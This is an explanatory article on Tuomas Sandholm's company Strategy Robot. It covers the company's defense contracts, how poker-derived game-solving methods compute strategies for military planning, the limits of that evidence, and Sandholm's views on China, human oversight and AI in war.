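# Tuomas Sandholm's Strategy Robot and game-theoretic AI for military planning

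## What is Strategy Robot, and what has it done for the US military?

Strategy Robot, Inc. is a software company in Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania, that applies game theory to military planning. Its programs work out strategies for conflicts with an intelligent opponent who is doing the same. Tuomas Sandholm, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, founded the company in 2018, a year after a poker program from his laboratory beat four leading professionals. Its customers are defense, intelligence and other government agencies. It has had contracts with the Army and the Air Force, and the company says it has worked on a planning problem for the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer. Little of this work is public, and what is known comes from contract data, a few press reports and Sandholm's own statements.

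Sandholm is from Finland and did his compulsory military service there as a pilot in the Air Force Academy, rising to second lieutenant, according to Pittsburgh Magazine's *Chasing Rabbits*. He then studied industrial engineering in Helsinki, moved towards computer science and game theory, and took his doctorate in the United States. He has been starting companies for almost as long as he has been a researcher. The first large one, CombineNet, ran more than 800 big procurement auctions between 1997 and 2010, covering over $60 billion of spending, according to his speaker biography for ICML, a machine-learning conference. His algorithms also run the US national kidney exchange, which finds swaps among patients whose willing donors do not match them. According to the Alfred Kordelin Foundation's *Professor Tuomas Sandholm Develops AI That Saves Lives*, that work dates to 2010, and Strategy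 Robot is his newest company.

### Why poker mattered

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. An imperfect-information game is a situation in which each of several decision-makers knows things the others do not. Poker is an example because players see their own cards but not their opponents', unlike in chess, where both players see the whole board.

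In poker, every bet gives away something about a player's hidden cards. If a player bets only on the best hands, opponents soon stop calling, so the player must also bet on some weak hands, often enough that opponents can't learn much from a bet. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019), Pluribus, a six-player poker program that Sandholm built with his doctoral student Noam Brown, calculates how it would act with every hand it could hold and then balances its strategy across all of them. Military commanders have a similar problem, since switching on a radar to look for enemy aircraft also exposes the radar, and a feint works only if it looks like a real attack.

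Two-player poker is also a zero-sum game, meaning that one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. The exact standard of safe play in such games is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each move at random a third of the time, and no opponent can beat that strategy on average. If a player instead chooses rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds, loses a quarter and ties the rest, for an average gain of a quarter point per round. That quarter point is the strategy's exploitability, or how much worse it does against an opponent's best reply than an equilibrium strategy would.

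A person can find the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors with a pencil in a few minutes. With many actors and choices, finding one by hand becomes impossible, the computer scientist Yevgeniy Vorobeychik says in Washington University in St. Louis' *Artificial intelligence takes on complex strategic interactions*. Computational game theory is the design of algorithms that compute strategies for games of that size. Poker was a good test for the field because it has clear rules, a score, and human experts to beat, but it was never meant to be the only use. Card Player's *Poker Bot Technology Being Applied By US Military* quotes Neil Burch, then a poker researcher at the University of Alberta, who said in 2015 that most of the work had gone into general techniques, with poker as the place to try them.

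A wargame is an exercise or simulation in which sides make decisions in an imagined conflict. Military planners call their own side Blue and the adversary Red, and they use wargames partly to test a course of action, which is a candidate plan that the staff compares with others before the commander chooses. Sandholm told Card Player that the simulated opponent usually has only a handful of strategies. People who train against such a limited opponent may learn habits that a real enemy can exploit. The company made a similar criticism in a proposal to the Air Force, whose abstract appears in HigherGov's *FA864921C0006*, an entry in a commercial database of federal contracts. The company wrote that military planning relies on simulations and tabletop exercises "(or worse: gut feel)" that explore Blue's and Red's options poorly. The company sells a solution to this problem, so it has an interest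 in describing it this way, but the description does explain the product's purpose, which is to search both sides' options by computer instead of having people write a script for Red.

### From university laboratory to defense contractor

Strategy Robot was incorporated in Delaware on February 28, 2018, and registered as a federal contractor 26 days later, according to the registration data in HigherGov's *Strategy Robot*. Its main asset was existing code. After the 2017 poker win, Carnegie Mellon University announced that it had licensed the technology exclusively to another Sandholm company, Strategic Machine. By July 2019, according to the university, both companies held exclusive licenses to the strategic reasoning technology that Sandholm's laboratory had developed over 16 years. Strategic Machine's license covered poker, other gaming, business and medicine, and Strategy Robot's covered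 defense and intelligence.

The one exception was the poker-specific code written for Pluribus, a joint project with Facebook, which Carnegie Mellon University stated would not go into defense applications. But in the scientific paper on Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm disclosed that both owned a share of Strategy Robot, and that game-solving code already licensed to the two companies made up the bulk of the program (quoted in *Let's Read*, a reader's guide to the paper). So the exception covered only the code that was new and specific to poker, and the general game-solving code remained available for military use. The military had also helped pay for that general code, since the Army Research Office supported the university's poker research alongside the National Science Foundation.

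### The public contracts

| Date | Customer | Work | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | Army, through the Defense Innovation Unit | Military simulations | $10 million over two years, in press reports |
| From November 2018 | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | An Air Force planning problem | Not public |
| December 2020 to August 2022 | Air Force | More general Air Force planning problems | $2,699,987 |
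| Not public | Army | Not public | $249,999 |
| By January 2026 | Missile Defense Agency | Right to compete for future orders | $500 |

The press reported the first contract in January 2019. According to Card Player, the company had won a two-year, $10 million Army contract in August 2018 through the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the US military. The trade press gave the same month and sum. Monch's *Poker Robot Implementing Defense Innovation Unit Programme* says the Defense Innovation Unit itself awarded the contract, to investigate how to apply Sandholm's algorithms to military simulations. The two versions are compatible, because the unit often works with a branch of the armed forces. U.S. Army's *Prototyping agreements awarded for Autonomous Tactical Vehicle System* describes one such case, in which an Army office and the unit jointly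 issued "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the ordinary procurement rules. Strategy Robot's contract may have taken that form. Card Player credits another magazine with the story, so the agreement between the reports is weaker confirmation than it seems.

Neither report makes clear whether $10 million was a ceiling or the amount the government spent. Federal data suggest it was a ceiling but don't settle the question. In May 2026, Sweetspot's *STRATEGY ROBOT INC*, a directory entry built on federal award data, listed four awards totaling $9,000,486, which is less than $10 million for all the company's federal work. The amounts listed for the Air Force ($2,749,987), the Army ($249,999) and the Missile Defense Agency ($500) add up to $3,000,486, exactly $6 million short of that total. The missing $6 million might be spending under the 2018 contract, but the entry gives no agency,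 date or purpose for it. If the total is complete, the 2018 contract brought in at most about $6.25 million, the missing sum plus the Army's amount. The true figure could be higher if the directory leaves out some kinds of agreement, and no itemized federal record of the contract is available to check.

The work for the Joint Chiefs is known from a single sentence in the company's Air Force proposal, reproduced by HigherGov. The company wrote that it had been working since November 2018 on "a certain important Air Force planning problem class" for the Chairman. That work began three months into the Army contract, and the two could be one project, but no public document connects them. Press reports describe the Army contract as work on simulations, while the proposal describes an Air Force planning problem. The company did not reveal in the abstract which problem it was or what the Chairman's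 staff did with the results.

The Air Force award is the best documented. It came through the Small Business Innovation Research program, which funds a short Phase I to test an idea and then a larger Phase II to develop it. Strategy Robot's Phase II contract with the Air Force Research Laboratory ran from December 14, 2020, to August 11, 2022, at a fixed price of $2,699,987. The company proposed to extend its work for the Chairman to Air Force planning problems that were "more general in several important ways." HigherGov lists the contract as complete and the full sum as obligated, or legally committed by the government. It also estimates that the contract supported about nine full-time staff. It lists 645 bidders, but that number probably covers a whole open call for ideas rather than this contract alone. Sweetspot's Air Force total is exactly $50,000 higher than this contract, probably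 because it includes the earlier Phase I award.

Later contracts are harder to trace. HigherGov dates the company's most recent award to February 20, 2024, but gives no amount or customer; it may be the Army's $249,999 award. In January 2026, Strategy Robot appeared as number 2,051 in the Missile Defense Agency's *List of Scalable Homeland Innovative Enterprise Layered Defense (SHIELD) Contract Holders* (2026). SHIELD has a ceiling of $151 billion, shared among all holders. The agency made 2,440 awards in three rounds, according to figures in EnvZone's *Missile Defense Agency Awards 340 More SHIELD Contracts in $151B IDIQ Program* (2026). Holders include Boeing and the University of Notre Dame. An award allows its holder to compete for later orders, as SRC (2026), another holder, explained when announcing its own. Strategy Robot's public totals include only $500 from the Missile Defense Agency.

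The Pentagon was still looking for software of this type in 2026. Between May and June, the Office of the Secretary of Defense invited small firms to propose an engine for generating courses of action and for wargaming, according to Sweetspot's *Game-Theoretic AI for Robust Course of Action (COA) Generation and Wargaming* (2026). The office wanted software that finds approximate Nash equilibria in large zero-sum games with imperfect information, according to the text of the call carried by G2Xchange. The resulting plans must beat those of expert human planners, and commanders must be able to understand them. The software should run on ordinary workstations rather than large clusters of graphics chips. Applicants also needed a mature prototype with measured results against expert human teams. The specification closely matches Strategy Robot's line of work, including the complaint that planners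 explore a tiny fraction of the possible plans, but it mentions no company, and neither listing identifies a winner.

### The fellowship is separate money

Sandholm also receives Pentagon funding as a professor. In 2023 the Department of Defense made him a Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellow, one of ten that year, with $3 million over five years for basic research. This is a university award and should not be counted as company income. Carnegie Mellon University's *DOD Selects Sandholm for Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellows* describes his subject as computational game theory that will help the department plan against intelligent adversaries. It also identifies him as the founder and chief executive of Strategy Robot. His undated speaker biography for ICML also lists both positions. The 2019 licenses covered technology that his laboratory had already developed, but it is not public whether the company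 has rights to what the fellowship produces.

### Products and uses

*Strategy Robot*, a page in the company directory Craft, lists a platform called the Game Solving System, a product that generates courses of action, and a family of products for "portfolio planning and deployment." In defense, a portfolio usually means the mix of weapons and other equipment that a force buys and positions, so the portfolio products presumably concern what to acquire and where to put it. The platform includes what the directory calls opponent exploitation, which in game theory means deliberately departing from the safe equilibrium strategy to take advantage of a particular opponent's mistakes.

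Sandholm gave the fullest public list of the military problems in a November 2025 interview. They range from single engagements to national strategy. The smallest involve tactics for fighter aircraft, where pilots rely on sensors and each side has only partial information. Larger problems include how to use drone swarms and aircraft carriers with their escorts. The largest involve modeling nuclear deterrence to try to determine when a threat keeps the peace and which moves would escalate or calm a crisis.

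This list comes from Coconote's *Game Theory, AI, and Kidney Exchange* (2025), a machine-written summary of the interview rather than a transcript, so it needs some caution. The wording may not be Sandholm's, and the summary may not distinguish products in use from projects under way or ideas. One part of the list has some support in *Podcasts*, a thread on the forum of the Finnish investment firm Inderes, where a listener's post about what appears to be the same episode also mentions models for defense technology and for preventing nuclear escalation. None of the contract records mentions carriers, drones or nuclear weapons.

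Coconote's summary also describes the company as profitable and "bootstrapped" (grown without outside investors), and the "robot" in its name as a metaphor for generating strategies. Based on that description, the products are decision-support software that recommends actions to a person, who decides whether to take them.

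## How does game-solving software plan against an enemy, and has it been shown to work?

Suppose Blue has two sites, worth 3 points and 1 point, and enough air defense for only one. Red attacks one site without knowing which one Blue chose to defend. The attack fails if Blue defended that site; otherwise, Blue loses the site's points.

If Blue always defends the first, more valuable site, Red's best reply is to attack the second, and Blue loses 1 point every time. Blue can do better by choosing at random. If Blue defends the first site with probability *p*, it loses 3(1 − *p*) points on average when Red attacks there and *p* points on average when Red attacks the second site. Red will attack the site where Blue's average loss is larger, so Blue's safest choice is to make the two losses equal, which happens at *p* = 3/4. Blue then loses 0.75 points on average wherever Red attacks. Always defending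 the first site has an exploitability of 0.25, the difference between 1 and 0.75.

| Blue's plan | Average loss if Red attacks the first site | If Red attacks the second site | If the second site is really worth 3 and Red attacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend the first site | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Defend the first site 3/4 of the time | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| Defend each site half the time | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

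By the same arithmetic, Red should attack the less valuable site three times out of four, because Blue guards the more valuable one so heavily. A wargame designer who scripts Red to go after the most valuable target would never test Blue against this strategy.

Now suppose that Blue's planners misjudged the second site and it is really worth 3. The 3/4 mix leaves that site open three quarters of the time, so Red attacks it and Blue loses 2.25 on average. The correct mix, half and half, would lose only 1.5. The software perfectly solved the game it was given but still recommended a bad plan. Its guarantee covers anything Red can do inside the model, but not a wrong value or a move that nobody entered.

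### How software solves larger games

Most game-solving programs learn by self-play, in which the program repeatedly plays both sides and adjusts each side's strategy. A common method bases these adjustments on each action's regret, which is how much better the action would have done, in total over all rounds so far, than what the player actually did.

Suppose both sides in the two-site game begin by choosing at random. Blue loses 1 point on average but would have lost only 0.5 by always defending the first site. That action therefore has a regret of 0.5, and the program switches Blue to it. Red also switches to the first site, but Blue is now defending it, so Red moves to the second site within two more rounds. Blue's regret for leaving the second site open then grows each round, and after the eighth round Blue starts defending it some of the time. The strategies keep shifting, but their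 averages approach the equilibrium.

Poker programs apply this rule at every decision. After each simulated hand, the program reviews one player's choices, calculates what the alternatives would have earned, and makes the better ones more likely next time. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10<sup>161</sup> decision points, too many for any computer to go through even once. Brown and Sandholm (2017) describe how Libratus, the poker program behind Sandholm's 2017 win, handled this problem.

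Libratus first solved a smaller version of the game. This version allowed only some bet sizes, since a bet of $101 is nearly the same as a bet of $100. It also grouped similar hands, reducing 2.4 billion possibilities in the last betting round to 1.25 million. Self-play on this smaller game produced a "blueprint," a strategy for the whole game that was detailed in the early rounds and crude in the later ones.

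When a real hand reached the later rounds, Libratus built and solved a detailed version of the rest of the game. This is hard because the right way to play one part of a game with hidden information depends on what the players would have done in other parts. Earlier programs assumed that the opponent had been following the blueprint, and an opponent who played differently could exploit this. Libratus instead solved a modified game in which the opponent, with each possible hand, could either play on or take the amount that hand was worth under the blueprint. A good strategy for the modified game can't leave the opponent much better off, whatever the opponent holds. Brown and Sandholm proved that if the estimates of those amounts are off by at most Δ, the resulting strategy is at most 2Δ more exploitable than the best strategy that differs from the blueprint only in that part of the game.

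They also tested the method on small versions of poker, where they could calculate exploitability exactly. The new method cut exploitability to less than a quarter of the blueprint's in every game. The older method did better in one game, but in another it made the strategy nearly ten times as exploitable as the blueprint.

During the match, the last part of Libratus recorded which bet sizes the professionals used most and which of those were furthest from the sizes in its blueprint, then calculated proper responses to some of them overnight. Military planners would have the same problem if an enemy did something they had left out. The rules of poker define every legal bet, so Libratus could always add a missing one, but nobody has a complete list of what an enemy might do.

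Double oracle methods shrink the game in another way. They start with a few plans for each side and solve that small game. Then they search all possible plans for each side's best reply, add those replies to the list, and solve again. In the two-site game, the list might start with Blue defending the first site and Red attacking it. Red's best reply is to attack the second site, and Blue's best reply to that is to defend the second site. Solving the game with all four plans gives the 3/4 mix, and the method stops because neither side has a better reply. In a large game, the hope is that it stops after listing only a small fraction of the possible plans. It produces a short list of whole plans with a probability for each, which a military staff could read more easily than a table of billions of poker decisions. No public document shows which of these methods Strategy Robot's products use.

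### The poker results

In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four professionals who specialized in two-player no-limit hold'em. The four shared a $200,000 prize pool, with more going to those who did better. Libratus finished $1,766,250 ahead in chips, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. It won an average of about $14.70 per hand and beat each of the four individually.

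Most of Libratus's advantage seems to have come from re-solving during play. Brown and Sandholm found that its blueprint alone roughly broke even against the best earlier poker program, while the version that re-solved the later rounds won clearly.

Pluribus extended the approach to six players in 2019. In the main test, one copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of 13. Brown and Sandholm (2019) measured its winnings at 48 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand, with a standard error of 25. That is a high win rate against such strong opponents, although the statistical evidence is weaker than for Libratus. Pluribus was also cheap. Its blueprint took eight days to compute on one 64-core server, which would have cost about $144 to rent. It played on two ordinary processors.

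### Games with more hidden information

A Texas hold'em player can have only 1,326 different private hands. When Libratus re-solved part of a hand, it had to consider every combination of private cards that fit what both players had seen, which is feasible with so few possibilities. A commander who doesn't know where dozens of enemy units are faces far more.

Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, is closer to that situation. It has more than 10<sup>33</sup> possible arrangements. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, point out that the poker methods need more computation as the amount of hidden information grows, which makes them impractical for Stratego. Their program, Ataraxos, trains one neural network through self-play to choose moves and another to predict the opponent's hidden pieces.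 Before each move, it samples many possibilities for those pieces, plays out the candidate moves against them, and adjusts its choice based on the results. Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Training it cost a few thousand dollars.

Search methods closer to those of the poker programs have also made progress. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) reports superhuman play in Fog of War chess, where players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to.

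This weakens the objection that real conflicts involve too much hidden information for such methods to work, but the methods still need an accurate model of the conflict. Ataraxos learned from a simulator that could update millions of game positions per second. Sokota and colleagues conclude that practical AI is now within reach for many problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed." Stratego's rules are short, so a simulator can follow them exactly. Nobody can simulate air combat over a disputed strait that exactly, because the result depends on weapons that have never been used against each other and on crews whose skill is uncertain.

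Military simulators are also slow to work with. Slides in *Wargaming and AI for All* (2023), from AFWERX, the Air Force's office for bringing in outside technology, describe wargames built on Defense Department simulators as time-consuming to design, with too few runs for good statistics. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, has sought a faster alternative. Its *SBIR*, a call for proposals from small companies, asks for simplified models that can quickly evaluate a course of action. Speed would allow much more self-play, but a simplified model has more room for the kind of error that ruined Blue's plan in the two-site game. Self-play can make such an error worse, because it searches for whatever scores best and may settle on a plan that works only in the simulator.

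### More than two sides, or interests that overlap

The strongest guarantees apply to games with two players whose interests are exactly opposed. There, a player can calculate an equilibrium strategy alone, without worrying about which equilibrium the other player has in mind. This stops being true with three or more players. Brown and Sandholm illustrate the problem with a game in which each player picks a spot on a ring and tries to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player calculates one separately, they will probably not end up evenly spaced. Finding an equilibrium also becomes much harder, and no known method does it efficiently for large games with three or more players.

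Pluribus won without those guarantees, so they aren't always necessary. But six-player poker is simple in one respect, because the rules forbid players to cooperate. The Australian Army Research Centre similarly criticizes chess, Go and poker programs for assuming pure competition with opponents and little or no communication with teammates.

Many military situations also have outcomes that are bad for everyone. *Computing Nash Equilibria in Multiplayer DAG-Structured Stochastic Games with Persistent Imperfect Information* (Ganzfried, 2020) models a confrontation in the South China Sea between one Blue ship and three Red vessels. Each player knows its own strength but not the others'. Every action adds to a running hostility score, and if the score reaches 300, fighting breaks out and all four players lose 200 points. If Blue wins before that, it gains 100 points and each Red vessel loses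 100. If Red wins, Blue loses 100 and each Red vessel gains 100.

A zero-sum model can't represent this. It would have to treat Blue's loss of 200 as Red's gain, so the software would plan against a Red that wants a war. That mistake would leave out most of the problem of nuclear deterrence, one of the uses on Sandholm's list, because deterrence depends on both sides wanting to avoid the same outcome.

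Ganzfried's algorithm came close to an equilibrium in the naval game, meaning that no player could gain much by changing strategy alone. This result measures how well the algorithm solved the game, but it doesn't establish what Blue should do if the Red vessels are playing a different equilibrium. The game's payoffs also came from discussions with a domain expert.

### What is the evidence from military use?

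The clearest examples of practical use are in security scheduling. The U.S. Army's *Army game-theory research better allocates military resources, fight cancer* (2019) reports that the Transportation Security Administration, the Coast Guard and the Los Angeles Metro Rail were using earlier Army-funded game theory to schedule their resources. These problems resemble the two-site game. In the usual model, as Ganzfried describes it, the defender commits to a random schedule and the attacker then makes the best reply. The Army credits the schedules with lowering costs and making attacks less likely, but it gives no figures. Assigning patrols is also much simpler than planning a campaign in which both sides move, gather information and adapt for weeks.

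DARPA tried to bring the poker methods closer to that kind of problem in a program called Serial Interactions in Imperfect Information Games Applied to Complex Military Decision Making. Its goals included handling deception, chance, many interacting players and information that arrives gradually. It was also supposed to assess how well the new techniques worked for military purposes. DARPA lists the program as complete, but the listing gives no results.

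Sandholm's Pentagon fellowship covers some of the same topics and is aimed at strategic, operative and tactical planning, according to Carnegie Mellon University. The fellowship funds basic research, so even a successful result would be an algorithm and a proof or an experiment, rather than a test of a fielded planning system.

Park, Shim and Kim (2026) write in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* that several countries are developing software to generate courses of action, but that security restrictions make it hard to assess how mature the software is. Strategy Robot's contracts show that the military paid for the work, but they include no public measurements of how well it performed.

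*Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the few open tests, a small benchmark called COA-Bench. It has 50 invented scenarios, ranging from attacks on air defenses to humanitarian evacuations. For each scenario, the researchers kept one Blue plan fixed and generated Red plans at random. Blue won 92 percent of the simulated wargames when Red had a single plan and 82 percent when Red could choose the highest-scoring of eight, a difference of five scenarios.

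The direction of the result fits the argument for testing plans against a stronger Red, but the benchmark's design nearly guarantees it. Each plan gets a quality score based on its effectiveness, cost and risk. Red takes the plan with the highest score, and the best of eight random plans will almost always score higher than a single one. Unlike in the two-site game, Red doesn't look for a weakness in Blue's particular plan. COA-Bench also included no equilibrium solver or human planners, and Vidra and colleagues describe it as a research tool and don't claim that it represents real operations. The benchmark therefore gives almost no evidence about software like Strategy Robot's.

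### What the Pentagon asked for in 2026

The Pentagon's May 2026 call for game-theoretic planning software set a much higher standard than any public test has. The buyer was the Strategic Capabilities Office, according to Govly's *SBIR Solicitation*. The text carried by G2Xchange requires plans that beat expert planners, make sense to commanders and need only ordinary workstations. The most important criterion is whether the plans can defeat experienced red teams, the specialists who play the enemy. The plans must consist of parts that fit military doctrine, which rules out a single large neural network. The same design must handle both a fight between individual aircraft and an operation with thousands of assets on land, at sea and in the air. If planners stop the calculation early, they must still get a usable strategy, and it should improve the longer the software runs.

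The poker programs make some of this plausible. Pluribus ran on two processors, and planners could stop self-play at any point and use the strategy it had produced so far, although an early one may be poor. The programs are weaker evidence that the method would scale to military planning. It may also be difficult to make plans both readable and as strong as possible, since a plan built from familiar parts leaves out unfamiliar moves that could be better. The enemy, Red, isn't limited to those parts, so the software would have to test Blue's plans against a Red with more options than Blue.

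The red-team criterion is a good one because human opponents can look for mistakes in the model as well as in the strategy. But they would still be playing inside a simulation, so beating them wouldn't show that the simulation is accurate. The call is also limited to zero-sum games, which excludes crises in which both sides want to avoid a war.

No award notice has surfaced, and no public source shows whether Strategy Robot applied. Other offices sought related software that summer. DARPA's DISCORD program wanted an AI system to generate tactical options from live sensor data and simulation, with proposals due on July 9, according to Sweetspot's *Disruption through Intelligent Strategies, Counter Options, and Resilient Defenses (DISCORD)*. Govly lists game theory among the methods the system would combine. In July, Special Operations Command asked for software that could plan for both Blue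 and Red while coordinating a swarm of at least 200 drones, according to Sweetspot's *Replanning for Evasive Autonomy to Counter Threats* (2026). These calls are evidence of demand and suggest that the buyers did not consider the problem solved.

### How language-model planners differ

The Pentagon has also taken a different approach to planning software, using large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit announced Thunderforge, a project led by the company Scale AI, with Anduril and Microsoft as partners. Its AI agents use these models to help military staffs prepare and compare plans. The first intended users were the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe.

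A language model can work directly from orders, intelligence reports and doctrine and draft a plan in ordinary military language, without anyone first defining every move and putting a number on every outcome. This is a large advantage because much of what a staff knows is never entered into a simulator. A language model can also discuss an ally's political limits or an enemy's wish to avoid escalation, which a zero-sum model leaves out.

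But drafting a plausible plan doesn't involve calculating the enemy's best reply. A language model asked to play Red may sensibly attack the valuable site, but planners won't know how much a cleverer enemy could gain. A game solver can calculate that, though only for the game in its model. The language model could help by turning a staff's documents into a formal game for the solver. An error in that translation would have the same effect as the wrong value for Blue's second site, and it might be harder to notice in a model with thousands of entries.

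There is little public evidence on which approach produces better plans. The COA-Bench code includes a planner that uses a language model, but Vidra and colleagues did not evaluate it.

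## What does Sandholm say about AI in war?

Sandholm considers language models useful but less reliable for strategy than programs like his, according to Coconote's summary of his November 2025 interview. He has made broader claims about military AI since 2018, mostly in short remarks during conversations about other topics.

Sandholm made his most ambitious statement in December 2018, ten months after he founded Strategy Robot. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that game solving had almost no practical applications yet. His goal was for most military planning, or most business strategy, to use computational game theory within five or ten years. When Fridman asked whether automated systems would propose such plans, Sandholm said yes, but called this "more of a belief than a substantiated fact." The five-year mark passed in 2023, and in 2026 the Pentagon was still inviting proposals for this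 kind of software.

### Do planners consider too few strategies?

In its 2020 proposal to the Air Force, Strategy Robot complained about poorly explored options as part of a broader criticism of the military's approach. The company wrote in the abstract on HigherGov that most military settings are imperfect-information games, but the military does not treat them that way when it plans, replans during an operation or trains. Sandholm gave some background in an August 2023 talk, *The State of Representing and Solving Games*. He said people have mostly done game theory in their heads or on paper, so they have kept their models small and coarse and used judgment to apply the lessons to a far more complicated world.

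Sandholm is probably right that military staffs examine few of the possible plans, since they have limited time and people. But examining more plans doesn't always produce a better one. He told Fridman about a similar problem in poker, where a strategy based on a more detailed simplification of the game can do worse in the real game than one based on a cruder simplification. Every model of a war is also a simplification, so extra detail could make a plan worse without anyone noticing. Commanders may at least be slower to follow a model they know is rough.

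*Policy Roundtable*, a collection of essays on AI and international security, raises a different objection, citing a warning by Scharre and Horowitz. They note that AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, needed separate training for each game, and that such systems can fail outside the setting they were built for. This objection is weaker when applied to Sandholm's methods, which calculate a strategy from the rules of a game and don't need records of past play. If the rules change, the software can solve the new game, but someone has to write the new rules first, and there might not be time to do that after a surprise attack.

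### Falling behind China

In October 2023 Sandholm appeared in CBS News' *Can AI be trusted in warfare?*, a television report by Ted Koppel. He said the possibility of falling behind countries such as China in AI for military decisions keeps him up at night. He judged that China had caught up with the United States in AI overall and was much better at getting its military to adopt the technology. He gave no evidence for this in the broadcast, and his company sells AI meant to address the problem.

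Michèle Flournoy, a senior Pentagon official in the Obama administration, was less certain. "I don't think we know exactly how fast they're moving," she said. But she shared his sense of urgency, arguing that if the United States waited for an attack on Taiwan before buying what it needed, the fighting would be over before any of it arrived. Flournoy had also told Congress that China's government can demand help from any company or scientist. That power could explain faster adoption, though it doesn't guarantee working software.

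Sandholm's view that the two countries were level in AI overall is also open to dispute. Tarun Chhabra of the AI company Anthropic has since put the best American models six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones, in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*. Anthropic makes some of those American models, which are general-purpose systems rather than military planners. There is no public comparison of the two countries' game-solving software for war, the area that worried Sandholm most.

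Even if Sandholm is right about China, racing may not be the best response. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) argued that leading in AI "does not mean winning" and that the United States should also talk to China and Russia about military AI, including its use in nuclear command. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*, the writer Sebastian Mallaby suggests that somewhat more powerful Chinese AI might even be stabilizing. Sarah Kreps, however, sees a danger in going slowly. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), she argues that the main risk is a long period of uncertainty before AI matches people across most kinds of work, during which rivals may miscalculate. She is writing about AI much more general than planning software, so her argument supports Sandholm only indirectly.

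Game theory, Sandholm's field, is one way to think about this disagreement. He told Fridman that when two players' interests partly overlap, both can end up worse off than necessary. An arms race may be such a game. If both countries rush untested planning software into service, each could be less safe than if both had waited. The fear of falling behind makes most sense once a war seems likely, when relative strength matters most.

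Flournoy also insisted on ethical limits, including that the military deploy only AI that is safe and explainable. She didn't expect a democracy to let AI make "large campaign-level decisions." Sandholm's goal of using game theory for most planning is compatible with that expectation, as long as people choose which plans to carry out. Explainability is harder for him to provide. He told Fridman that equilibrium strategies come with guarantees of quality but can be as hard to understand as a neural network's output.

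Koppel asked what would happen if an adversary ignored such limits. Flournoy replied that the United States condemns war crimes and responds with sanctions rather than committing the same crimes. When Koppel brought up Hiroshima and Nagasaki, she conceded the point and said she hoped the country would keep to its principles. Her limits therefore depend on political will, and a widespread fear of falling behind would make them harder to maintain.

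### Oversight in both directions

Sandholm told CBS that people should oversee AI and AI should also oversee people, and that the balance between the two would shift over time. He reasoned that humans make almost all the mistakes he sees and overestimate how well they make decisions.

Sandholm used the 2017 poker match as an example. He told Fridman that betting sites made Libratus a four- or five-to-one underdog and still gave it a 50% chance after it had beaten the professionals three days in a row. The bettors clearly had too much faith in the human players, but that is weak evidence about military commanders.

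Research on decisions in general partly supports Sandholm. MIT describes the work of an economist named Rambachan, who says people are bad at combining data into accurate predictions but good at using soft information that nobody has turned into numbers. Much of what a commander knows about an enemy's intentions is soft information. In *Your Honor*, Conzo (2026) describes a study of American judges who received advice from an algorithm. The study found that AI does not always improve human decisions. Sandholm has good grounds for saying that people decide badly, but it doesn't follow that an AI overseer would fix the problem.

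AI oversight could begin with software that checks a staff's plan before the commander approves it. In the earlier example with two sites, the software would warn against always defending the more valuable one. The military could also require the commander to answer the warning in writing. A person would still make the final decision under either arrangement, but not if the software could block an order. Sandholm doesn't say in the broadcast how far he would go, who would decide when to change the balance between human and machine control, or what evidence would justify the change.

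Such a shift would require a track record, and war provides few chances to build one. Jason Les, one of the four professionals who lost to Libratus, told CBS that he would not have trusted its advice at first and gained confidence only over thousands of hands. Sandholm had raised the underlying problem in 2018, when he told Fridman that military strategy has no final hand, so it is hard to know whether a move was good.

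Human oversight could also weaken as people rely more on the software. According to Coconote's summary, Sandholm worries that heavy use of generative AI erodes people's own abilities, partly because of the gap between students' performance on homework, which they do with such tools, and on exams. Officers who leave planning to a game solver could lose skills in the same way and then be less able to catch its mistakes.

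### Do people choose the ends and algorithms the means?

Coconote's summary of the 2025 interview paraphrases Sandholm as arguing that people should decide what is worth achieving and algorithms should work out how to achieve it. He made a similar distinction in a 2017 interview, which Buteau quotes in *Lessons from Tuomas Sandholm*, where he put the boundary between people and AI at "modeling versus solving," with people doing the modeling.

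Sandholm gives the example of kidney exchange. The software searches pairs of patients and incompatible donors for rings, in which each donor gives a kidney to the next pair's patient, and for chains, which start with a donor who wants no kidney in return. Sandholm told the Alfred Kordelin Foundation that there are more possible combinations than atoms in the universe, so no person could find the best one by hand.

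People still choose what counts as best. Suppose one combination gives three patients 10 extra years each, and another gives two patients 18 extra years each. Which is better depends on whether the goal is the most transplants or the most years of life, since the second provides one fewer transplant but adds 36 years in total rather than 30. People can debate that choice openly, and the algorithm will apply whichever rule they adopt.

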